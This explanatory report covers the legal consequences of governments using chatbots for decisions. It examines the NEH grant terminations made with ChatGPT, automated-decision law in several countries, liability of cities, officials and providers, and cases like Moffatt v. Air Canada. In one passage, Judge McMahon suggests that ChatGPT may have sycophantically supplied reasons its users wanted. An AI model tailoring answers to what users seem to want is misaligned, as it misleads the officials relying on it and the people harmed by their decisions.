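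The judge wrote that if a secret formula can't satisfy due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it, and he did not require the company to reveal its trade secrets. A city using a chatbot couldn't solve the same problem by publishing the model, even if OpenAI agreed, because nobody can find the reason for refusing a garage in billions of numbers. The city could instead give the applicant a measurement and a rule to check. Due process protects only people with something to lose, such as a job under contract or a permit that the law entitles them to, so an applicant for a purely discretionary favor may have no claim.

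### How ChatGPT sorted 1,400 humanities grants

The most detailed evidence of how officials adopted a chatbot's answers comes from a federal case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Endowment (NEH) is an agency that funds research, museums and archives. In early April 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending, terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on May 7, 2026, that the terminations were unlawful. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes step by step how the staff adopted the chatbot's answers.

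NEH employees first rated grants awarded since January 2021 as "high," "medium," "low" or "not applicable" for their connection to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology," which Trump's executive orders opposed. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to cut among those rated "not applicable." He pasted the short description of each into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, in less than 120 characters total.

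Fox did not define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. He and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Many of ChatGPT's answers applied the term very broadly.

| Grant | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's pavilion for a whale skeleton | The museum wanted an inclusive experience |
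| Repairs to Albany's oldest surviving Dutch colonial building | The work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture |
| An edition of the inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It would add to the understanding of Roman history and law |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops radio concerts | They would share cultural heritage |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873 | The event affected Black civil rights |

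ChatGPT also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a reading program for veterans in West Texas, on the grounds that the reading program "focuses on veterans."

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cut grants, and supplied them. That would be sycophancy, but she cited no test of it in her opinion, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. The prompt's wording alone could explain much of the result, because almost any project about history or culture relates "at all" to diversity in some sense.

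Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the NEH staff's ratings to produce the final lists. The government couldn't name one case in which he read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, received the lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then sent the termination notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

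DOGE canceled 1,057 grants because this process, which used ChatGPT, had linked them to DEI. It also canceled hundreds that had not been marked as DEI. According to McMahon, it canceled those because they had been awarded under President Biden.

### "The devil made me do it"

The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had made any classification by viewpoint. But DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. McMahon rejected the argument, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that once officials adopt its classifications in an official action, those classifications are the government's own.

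She voided the terminations on three grounds. One was that they violated the First Amendment, because DOGE withdrew money from private scholars and institutions over viewpoints it disliked or their association with the previous administration. ChatGPT had mislabeled many projects, but that made no difference because DOGE canceled them for the viewpoint it believed they had.

They also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In hundreds of cases, the only reason ChatGPT wrote was that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal," "immigrant" and "gay." When lawyers asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he said it focused on "a singular race."

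The third ground was that DOGE had no legal power to terminate the grants. Congress had given authority over NEH's grants to its chairperson, who normally acts with advice from a council of private citizens. McMahon called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf." This ground concerns two DOGE employees taking over another official's job, and it would apply equally if they had chosen the grants by hand. McMahon did not hold that using ChatGPT is an unlawful subdelegation. If McDonald had typed the same prompt and freely adopted the answers, this ground would have been much weaker, but the two constitutional violations would have remained.

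McMahon expressly declined to decide whether the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious," though some reports say the court found that they were. The plaintiffs made that claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, and the opinion lists it first among their arguments. Recent Supreme Court orders have left it unclear whether such claims about canceled grants belong in her court, and success on this claim would have brought the plaintiffs no additional relief. She did write that treating race or sex as a sign of waste was irrational, but that was part of her equal protection analysis.

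Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, argues that language models are tools and that officials should use them only where they can meaningfully check the output. He also points out that the exchanges with ChatGPT made the government's motive plain, which is extremely rare in constitutional cases. He goes too far in saying that the user "explicitly asked the chatbot to discriminate," since the prompt mentioned neither race nor sex. The proof came from the prompt, the written answers and Fox's testimony together.

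The plaintiffs got this evidence only after McMahon ruled that the government's record was incomplete. The government had first given the court 27 documents, none of which showed any use of generative AI. After the ruling, it produced about 3,700 more.

Just after the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. The government had 60 days from the entry of judgment to do so. The plaintiffs had already appealed an earlier order that dismissed part of their case, filing on August 1, 2025, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. That appeal concerns the closing of NEH offices and programs, and ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* gave May 29, 2026,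 as the date for oral argument. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, though they may find its reasoning about ChatGPT persuasive.

### Which grounds apply to a city

Much of the reasoning carries over to American cities, but some of the law behind it does not.

| Ground | In the NEH ruling | For an American city |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Violated | Applies through the Fourteenth Amendment |
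| Equal protection | Violated | Applies through the Fourteenth Amendment, with the same test |
| No legal power | Violated, because Congress gave DOGE no such power | Depends on state law, the city charter and ordinances |
| "Arbitrary and capricious" | Not decided | The federal statute doesn't apply, but state law often has a similar rule |

New York State is an example of the last row. Under Article 78 of its civil practice rules, a court can void a city official's decision that is arbitrary and capricious. If a city there refused permits for ChatGPT's reasons about Dutch architecture and whale skeletons, an applicant could argue that the refusal was arbitrary and capricious, a question McMahon left undecided.

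A chatbot's bias is harder to challenge when its stated reasons don't show it. McMahon could treat the NEH terminations as explicit classifications because the spreadsheets named the groups. If a city's chatbot refused applications in Spanish more often but always gave parking as the reason, applicants would generally have to prove that the city intended to discriminate. Unequal results alone wouldn't be enough under the Constitution, although they can be under some civil rights statutes.

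A city could also face legal challenges because a chatbot's answers vary randomly. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village had demanded a 33-foot easement from a homeowner who wanted a water connection, but only 15 feet from others. The Supreme Court let her sue because a government may not intentionally treat one person differently from others in the same position without a rational basis. If two identical permit applications got different answers because of random sampling, the refused applicant could easily argue that the difference had no rational basis, but would find it harder to show that the city intended it. Under a state rule like New York's, the applicant could instead argue that a result that changes from one run to the next is arbitrary, without having to prove intent.

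### Specific duties in the European Union

Legislatures have also written rules for automated decisions. Most of these rules protect individuals, so they matter more when a city decides on a benefit or a permit than when it passes an ordinance.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The rule has exceptions for consent, for some contracts, and for decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A city might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each result.

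A 2023 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice makes that harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's recommendation on a benefit claim, whatever the city calls it. It isn't settled whether following most of a chatbot's suggestions, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did, would count as drawing strongly on them.

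The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk. For a city, these uses include deciding who gets essential public benefits and services, admitting students to schools, hiring and dismissing staff, dispatching emergency services, and controlling the safety of water supply or road traffic. Ordinary building permits, fees, zoning rules and contract awards aren't on the list. A system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can also fall outside the category, unless it profiles people.

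A city that uses a high-risk system will have to keep its logs, tell the people affected and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies will also generally have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and people can ask for an explanation of its role in decisions that seriously affect them. A city that puts a general-purpose chatbot to a high-risk use may take on the provider's much heavier duties, such as technical documentation and risk management.

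These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, including benefits and hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In the meantime, a European city still has to follow Article 22 and its own country's administrative law.

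### Duties in Britain, Canada and American states

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22. It generally lets a public body make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement if the body tells people about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and arranges for a human to intervene when they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. But the act doesn't change the Local Government Act's list of who may carry out a council's functions, so a council that let a chatbot decide planning applications could comply with data protection law and still lose a subdelegation case.

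Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make decisions and those that only assist an official. Departments must assess a system's impact before using it, publish the result, and explain decisions to the people affected. For the decisions with the greatest impact, a human must make the final choice. The directive doesn't bind cities. Under Quebec's law on public bodies, which covers municipalities, a city that uses personal information to make a decision exclusively by automated means must tell the person. If asked, it must disclose the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

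American state AI laws vary in whether they cover cities. Connecticut's 2023 law requires inventories and impact assessments of AI systems, but only from state agencies. Texas passed a law in 2025 that also covers local governments, with a code of ethics and minimum standards for systems that are a controlling factor in consequential decisions. Montana's 2025 law covers local governments too, and requires a human in an appropriate position of responsibility to review any AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges. A Montana resident could cite that law in asking a court to void an AI-generated permit refusal that no official had read.

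## Who is liable when the decision causes harm

If a court voids a permit refusal that no official had read, the applicant gets the permit, or at least a new decision, but needs a separate claim for damages to recover losses from the delay. In the United States, Canada and England, proving that the decision was unlawful isn't enough for such a claim. The applicant must generally show that somebody owed them a duty and broke it, and must also overcome governmental immunity, the rules that protect public bodies or officials from lawsuits for damages.

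A chatbot can't be sued and has no money. An applicant harmed by its decision can seek compensation from the city, the official who used the chatbot, the company that provides it or a contractor, any of which may have insurance.

### When an American city has to pay

Section 1983, a civil rights statute from 1871, lets people sue a city for damages if it violates their federal rights. *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) concerned New York City rules that forced pregnant employees to take unpaid leave. The Supreme Court held that a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because it employed the person responsible.

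A policy can be an ordinance, a decision by an official with the final say on a subject, or a failure to train staff that amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights. A custom is a practice so widespread that it works like a policy. If a permit office tells its clerks to follow the chatbot's recommendations, the resulting decisions are city policy, but the decisions of one clerk who secretly uses a private ChatGPT account against the rules generally aren't. A ban on chatbots reduces a city's exposure to liability, but if everyone ignores the ban, a court might find that using them is a custom.

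The applicant must also show that the city violated a federal right, which is usually harder. Misreading a zoning code is a mistake about local law, which doesn't by itself violate a federal right. In *Daniels v. Williams* (1986), a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had left on the stairs, and the Supreme Court held that negligence alone doesn't violate due process. A refused applicant would need to show something worse, such as discrimination or the lack of any fair way to contest the refusal.

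The Supreme Court held in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980) that a city that violates the Constitution can't avoid liability by claiming good faith. If a city canceled its own arts grants using a prompt like DOGE's, it could owe damages. Blaming ChatGPT wouldn't help if the court followed Judge McMahon in treating the output as the government's own.

State law governs claims of ordinary carelessness, and most states give cities some immunity. California's Government Code protects a city from claims over the grant or refusal of a permit when the law leaves the decision to the city. It also protects a city from claims over an employee's misrepresentation, even an intentional one. Illinois has similar provisions. The usual justification is that cities decide thousands of applications, that taxpayers would pay the damages, and that fear of lawsuits might lead officials to approve things they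 should refuse.

Wrong official advice rarely leads to compensation, even when a person gave it. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had asked a Navy employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him a rule that Congress had already changed, and the welder lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't recover them, because courts can't order the Treasury to pay money that Congress hasn't authorized. A chatbot whose training data stopped before the change could have made the same mistake.

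That case concerned federal money, but state courts are also reluctant to make cities pay for bad information. New York's highest court requires that the city owed the individual a "special duty" beyond what it owes the public. A business owner fined after following a wrong answer from New York's MyCity chatbot would have to prove such a duty, and the city would point to the warning on the page. The owner might do better to use the chatbot's answer as a defense against the fine. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of people who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after the commission told them they had the right to refuse.

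### Canada and England

Canadian cities can be liable for negligence much as private companies can, except for what courts call core policy decisions. In *Nelson (City) v. Marchi* (2021), a woman hurt her leg crossing a snowbank that the city's plows had left beside parking spaces. The city argued that its snow clearing was core policy, but the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. A council's choice to buy a permit chatbot instead of hiring another planner might be core policy, but a clerk's failure to notice that the chatbot had used the wrong setback almost certainly isn't.

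Canadian courts have also made local governments pay for wrong advice. In *Windsor Motors v. Powell River* (1969), British Columbia's Court of Appeal held a district liable because its license inspector had wrongly assured a car dealer that the zoning allowed his business on a site. A chatbot on a local government's website could give the same wrong assurance.

English courts ask whether the authority took on responsibility toward the person who relied on it. In *Ministry of Housing v. Sharp* (1970), a council was liable because a clerk had overlooked a registered charge on land and issued a clear search certificate. Another council was liable in *Welton v. North Cornwall* (1997) after its inspector demanded alterations to a guest house kitchen, most of which the food rules didn't require. But in *Tidman v. Reading* (1994), a man who relied on informal planning advice given by telephone lost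 his claim. An answer from a council's chatbot is probably closer to that telephone advice, while a certificate that software fills in and the council issues is closer to the one in *Sharp*.

People in England can also complain for free to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who can recommend a payment for poor administration. Councils usually follow the recommendations but don't have to.

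### Why Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong advice. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that travelers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, even if they had already traveled. It also linked to a page that gave the airline's actual rule, which didn't allow applications after the trip.

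Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the customer lost money as a result. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all five. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare, so the damages were C$650.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada owed C$812.02.

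Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

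A city couldn't avoid liability by calling its chatbot a separate entity either, but the rest of the ruling may not carry over as easily. It came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared defendant might have won on the same facts.

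The tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer. When a city issues permits to its residents, it is regulating them rather than selling to them. *Windsor Motors* suggests that a Canadian court could still find that the city owed a duty, but an American court would often find the city immune without deciding that question.

The remedy would differ too. Air Canada could charge the lower fare, but a city can't issue a permit that its own ordinance forbids just because its chatbot promised one. A resident who wins would more likely recover the money they wasted on architects' drawings than the value of the garage.

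Most importantly, Moffatt bought tickets because of the chatbot's answer. When a city refuses a permit, the applicant hasn't relied on the chatbot's answer and may never have seen it. Misrepresentation therefore fits bad advice to the public, but not a clerk's use of a chatbot to decide applications.

### What can happen to the official

Council members have the strongest protection. In *Bogan v. Scott-Harris* (1998), the Supreme Court gave local legislators absolute immunity for legislative acts, whatever their motives. Nobody could win damages from the Kingsland council members for voting for the data center ordinance, even if they hadn't read it.

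Other American officials have qualified immunity from federal claims, so they are liable only if they violated a right so clearly established that a reasonable official would have known about it. State laws add protection, and cities often pay the damages when an employee loses. Canadian statutes commonly protect officials, but not the city, from claims over acts done in good faith.

Officials are personally liable mostly for deliberate wrongdoing. In 1946 Maurice Duplessis, the premier of Quebec, had a restaurant owner's liquor license canceled because the man had posted bail for hundreds of Jehovah's Witnesses. In *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959), the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Duplessis to pay the owner about C$33,000. An official who trusts a chatbot too much hasn't done anything comparable, though one who knowingly uses it to invent a pretext for a refusal would be closer.

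Officials are more likely to lose their jobs. Tromsø's education director left her post over the invented sources, and the West Midlands chief constable retired after a controversy that was partly over a match Copilot had invented. After South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 because it cited invented sources, the responsible minister promised "consequence management for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance," according to iAfrica.

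Voters can punish council members only if they know what happened. Transformer published Kingsland's chat logs eight months after the council passed the data center ordinance. Lee Spell, who wrote the prompts, holds an appointed job, so voters cannot remove him directly. Dismissals and lost elections may make the next official more careful, but they do not compensate the person who was harmed.

### What OpenAI's terms leave to the city

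A city employee with a free or personal ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use*, in force since January 1, 2026, which forbid using output about an individual in ways that could have "a legal or material impact" on them, such as in housing, employment or legal decisions. Taken literally, the terms prohibit using ChatGPT's assessment of a named applicant to decide a permit, even if a clerk checks it. They may not cover a question about what the zoning code requires, since the answer isn't about an individual, and they also don't seem to cover a citywide ordinance.

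Users must also check output for accuracy before they use or share it, and they accept that any use is at their "sole risk." OpenAI limits its total liability to the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. For a free account like Spell's, the limit is $100. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, and nothing for lost profits. An organization that uses the service must also cover OpenAI's costs when a third party sues over that use, "to the extent permitted by law." That qualification matters to cities because some states don't let public bodies make open-ended promises of this kind.

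A city that buys ChatGPT Enterprise gets a different contract. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid over 12 months. A 2024 agreement for American government buyers also made the customer solely responsible. OpenAI has since revised its business agreement, effective January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks such changes.

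With liability limited to 12 months' fees, a city that pays $50,000 a year could recover at most that amount, and only if it first showed that OpenAI had broken the contract. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI did not promise that output would be accurate, so a wrong setback was not a breach.

OpenAI's usage policies apply on top of these contracts. *Usage policies* (2025), dated October 29, prohibited "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review." *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, replaces "decisions" with "actions" and defines these as steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. Both versions list housing, legal matters and essential government services among the sensitive areas. Victor Miller's plan to follow VIC's output on every vote would probably break this rule whenever a vote decided someone's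 housing permit.

The usage policies are looser than the Terms of Use. A clerk who reviews every recommendation complies with the usage policies but may still break the ban in the Terms of Use on using output about a person. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, have a separate clause for software agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It makes the user responsible for what the agents do and for supervising them. A city that let an agent send out permit refusals would have agreed in advance that it was responsible for them.

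A resident who didn't sign any of these contracts usually can't enforce them, though their lawyer could cite the duty to check output as evidence that the city was careless. The $100 limit doesn't apply to a claim that the resident brings directly against OpenAI, because the resident never agreed to it, but a legal basis for such a claim is hard to find.

### Suing the provider in the United States

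Some people have sued for defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Her reasons included that OpenAI had warned users about errors, that Walters hadn't shown the company was negligent, and that the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

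A plaintiff who can show lost business may have a stronger case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in 2025, alleging that customers canceled contracts because Google's AI-generated search summaries included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. A contractor who lost a city job because a chatbot invented a record of safety violations could make a similar claim. Defamation law wouldn't help a property owner whose setback the chatbot got wrong, because that error doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

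Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Courts have traditionally been unwilling to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of an encyclopedia wasn't liable to two people who needed liver transplants after consulting the book and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because charts are technical tools, like a compass. A chatbot that explains a zoning code resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts in some ways.

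Recent cases have moved toward treating chatbots as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the maker of a chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead insofar as they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle, so the case didn't produce a final ruling. Families have brought similar claims against OpenAI since August 2025.

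Those cases concern deaths. American product liability law generally leaves purely financial loss, such as rent paid during a delay, to contract law, and the owner waiting for a permit has no contract with OpenAI. A claim for negligent misrepresentation would also be difficult, because the chatbot gave its answer to the clerk and OpenAI didn't know the owner existed.

### The European Union's new rules

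The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and holds the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can't use its contract to exclude or limit this liability, so OpenAI's $100 limit would not apply to such a claim.

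The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, the destruction of data, and damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for business. It doesn't cover most purely financial loss. A homeowner may have a claim against the provider if a roof collapses on them because of a chatbot's wrong advice about a beam. But if the chatbot misreads the building code and delays their permit by ten months, they have no claim under the directive, though they may still have one under national law.

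Even the homeowner under the roof might have to argue that a product caused the harm, since the directive doesn't count mere information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. A provider might argue that the beam size was also mere information, and the homeowner would answer that defective software had generated it.

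In 2022, the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with more kinds of loss. It would have made claims under national fault rules easier to prove, in some cases by presuming that a defendant's carelessness had led to the AI's output. It wouldn't have created a new right to compensation for every wrong answer. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

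### Deloitte's refund

A city that gets an AI-written report from a consultant has a contract with somebody who was supposed to check it. The best-documented refund for such a report went to Australia's national government. Its employment department hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. The report contained a made-up quotation from a court ruling and cited research papers that don't exist.

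The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* include its emails with Deloitte. On July 1, 2025, three days before the final report was due, an official sent the firm a list of "formatting issues" that included three footnote links to missing pages. The sources behind those links may have been real, but the list was an early reason to look up the others. In late August a deputy secretary forwarded a journalist's findings that Deloitte had quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs, and had misspelled the judge's name. The deputy secretary asked for a "personal assurance" that the firm would verify the corrected version.

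Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the contract's value, according to Finance Department evidence to a Senate committee cited in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that the refund was just over A$97,000. iAfrica puts it at $290,000, apparently by mistake, since Fortune (2025) gives that figure in US dollars as the price of the whole report.

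The department maintained that the substance of the review still stood, which may explain why it accepted a partial refund. Contractors can also limit what they owe, and Deloitte's emails to the department carried a notice that a scheme approved under Australian professional standards legislation limits its liability. Losing future work could cost the firm more than the refund did. By December 2025 the Finance Department was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

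The refund went to the government that had bought the report. If a city refused someone a benefit because a consultant's report cited an invented source, the consultant might owe the city a refund, but the person refused the benefit would still need their own legal claim.

### Insurers and their AI exclusions

Liability insurance usually pays a city's legal fees and any damages, up to a limit. It doesn't determine whether the city is liable, so if the insurer refuses to pay, taxpayers cover the cost.

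Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, issued optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These policies mainly cover injuries, damaged property, and a few wrongs such as defamation. An exclusion could remove a city's cover if its chatbot defamed a contractor, but it would make little difference to a claim over a wrongly refused permit, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial loss.

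The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an exclusion for claims that arise from any actual or alleged use of AI. The exclusion is meant for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors. For cities, the closest equivalent is public officials' liability insurance, which covers errors in running a city. If a city's policy contained wording that broad, the insurer might refuse a claim because a clerk had used ChatGPT to summarize the file, even if the summary was accurate.

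Many local governments belong to risk pools instead of buying ordinary commercial policies. Cities and counties in a pool share losses and write their own terms, so the commercial exclusions apply to them only if the pool adopts them or its outside reinsurers require them. There appears to be no public count of how many municipal policies or pools now exclude AI. Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors, though a buyer may have to show how it tests its chatbot.

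### A wrongly refused permit in three countries

Suppose a furniture maker wants to build a workshop on a lot where the code allows one. The clerk asks a chatbot, which applies the rule for a neighboring district. The clerk copies its answer into a letter of refusal without opening the code. The furniture maker appeals and gets the permit ten months later. By then the delay has cost the furniture maker $40,000: $20,000 in rent for other premises, a $14,000 increase in the builder's price, and a lost $6,000 deposit on machinery.

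| | California | Ontario | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against the city | Breach of a mandatory duty | Negligence | Breach of official duty |
| What the owner must prove | The law left staff no choice and aimed to prevent this kind of loss | The city owed a duty of care and was careless | An official was at least negligent, and the owner used the available appeals |
| Claim against the clerk | Usually barred by immunity | Barred if the clerk acted in good faith | Barred, because the public body is liable instead |
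| Claim against the provider | Very unlikely to succeed | Unlikely to succeed | Outside the product directive |
| Who probably bears the $40,000 | The owner | Uncertain | The city, for most of it |

The California Supreme Court held in *Morris v. County of Marin* (1977) that the state's immunity for permit decisions covers only discretionary ones. The furniture maker could argue that the clerk had no discretion because the code entitled anyone who met its conditions to a permit. The furniture maker would still have to show that the rule was meant to protect applicants from financial loss. The city could defend itself by proving that it had used reasonable diligence, though that defense would be weak if the clerk hadn't opened the code.

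The owner could also claim that the delay was a temporary taking of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. *Landgate v. California Coastal Commission* (1998) makes that claim difficult. A state agency had delayed construction of a house for about two years because it was wrong about its legal powers, and the court treated this as a normal delay in the permit process.

Legal costs could deter the owner from suing. If suing would cost $25,000 in fees that the owner couldn't recover, winning $40,000 would leave them with only $15,000. They should expect to lose money by suing if their chance of winning is below 62.5% (25,000 ÷ 40,000).

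Ontario's Building Code Act requires the chief building official to issue a permit unless the project would break the law, and misreading the code isn't a core policy decision. It's less clear whether the city owes applicants a duty to protect them from purely financial loss. In *Kamloops v. Nielsen* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada held a city liable for failing to stop the construction of a house with defective foundations. But that case involved a building the city should have stopped, and a court might decide that someone wrongly refused a permit should rely on the statutory appeal, which doesn't compensate for lost time.

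Compensation is easier to get under German law. Under section 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the constitution, the public body pays when an official negligently breaches a duty owed to an individual, including the duty to decide an application according to law. The public body can reclaim the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The owner must have challenged the refusal, as the furniture maker did, because anyone who carelessly fails to use legal remedies loses the claim. The owner must also prove each item of loss, and the city might dispute whether the delay caused the price rise.

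The city's best defense would be that the clerk had adopted a reasonable interpretation of an unclear rule, which German courts don't regard as negligent. It wouldn't work here, because the clerk had applied the wrong district's rule.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap." People are normally responsible for a machine if they know how it will behave and can control it. If it learns from data, its makers and operators can't fully predict its behavior. Matthias thought it would therefore be unfair to blame them, which leaves nobody who can fairly be blamed.

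Several parties could be blamed in the furniture maker's case. The clerk could have consulted the code, a manager may have let refusals go out unchecked, and the city chose the chatbot. They needed to know only that the chatbot's answers can be wrong, which OpenAI's terms state, rather than predict its exact answer.

If the clerk had misread the code without a chatbot, the California owner would face the same immunity rules, the Ontario owner would face the same doubt about a duty of care, and the German owner would still probably recover most of the money. An owner can be left with the $40,000 loss because legislatures and courts decided, long before ChatGPT, how far to protect public money from such claims. This gap in compensation exists even when everyone agrees about who made the mistake.

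Matthias's argument is stronger when everybody has been careful. Suppose the city tested the chatbot well, an experienced clerk checked the answer against the code, and both missed an error that only an expert would have found. The refusal is still unlawful, but nobody was negligent. A negligence claim would then fail in Ontario, as would an ordinary official liability claim in Germany. Such cases also occur without a chatbot, but heavy use of one could make them more common.

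Using a chatbot can also leave nobody able to explain a decision, as with Kingsland's apartment moratorium. The council was still responsible for the moratorium, but a landowner who wanted to dispute the reason for one of its rules had no one to argue with. Neither compensation nor a finding that the city was liable would fix that.

When an error is nobody's fault, a legislature can still make compensation available by dropping the requirement of fault. German courts have faced this problem when a machine made an official decision nobody intended. In 1970, Germany's Federal Court of Justice denied compensation for an accident that followed a traffic light failure, because no official had been at fault. In 1986, it considered an accident in North Rhine-Westphalia, where a defect had given drivers on crossing roads a green light at the same time. That state had a statute that compensates people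 for unlawful measures by certain authorities, regardless of fault. The court treated the green light as such a measure and held that the driver could claim compensation.
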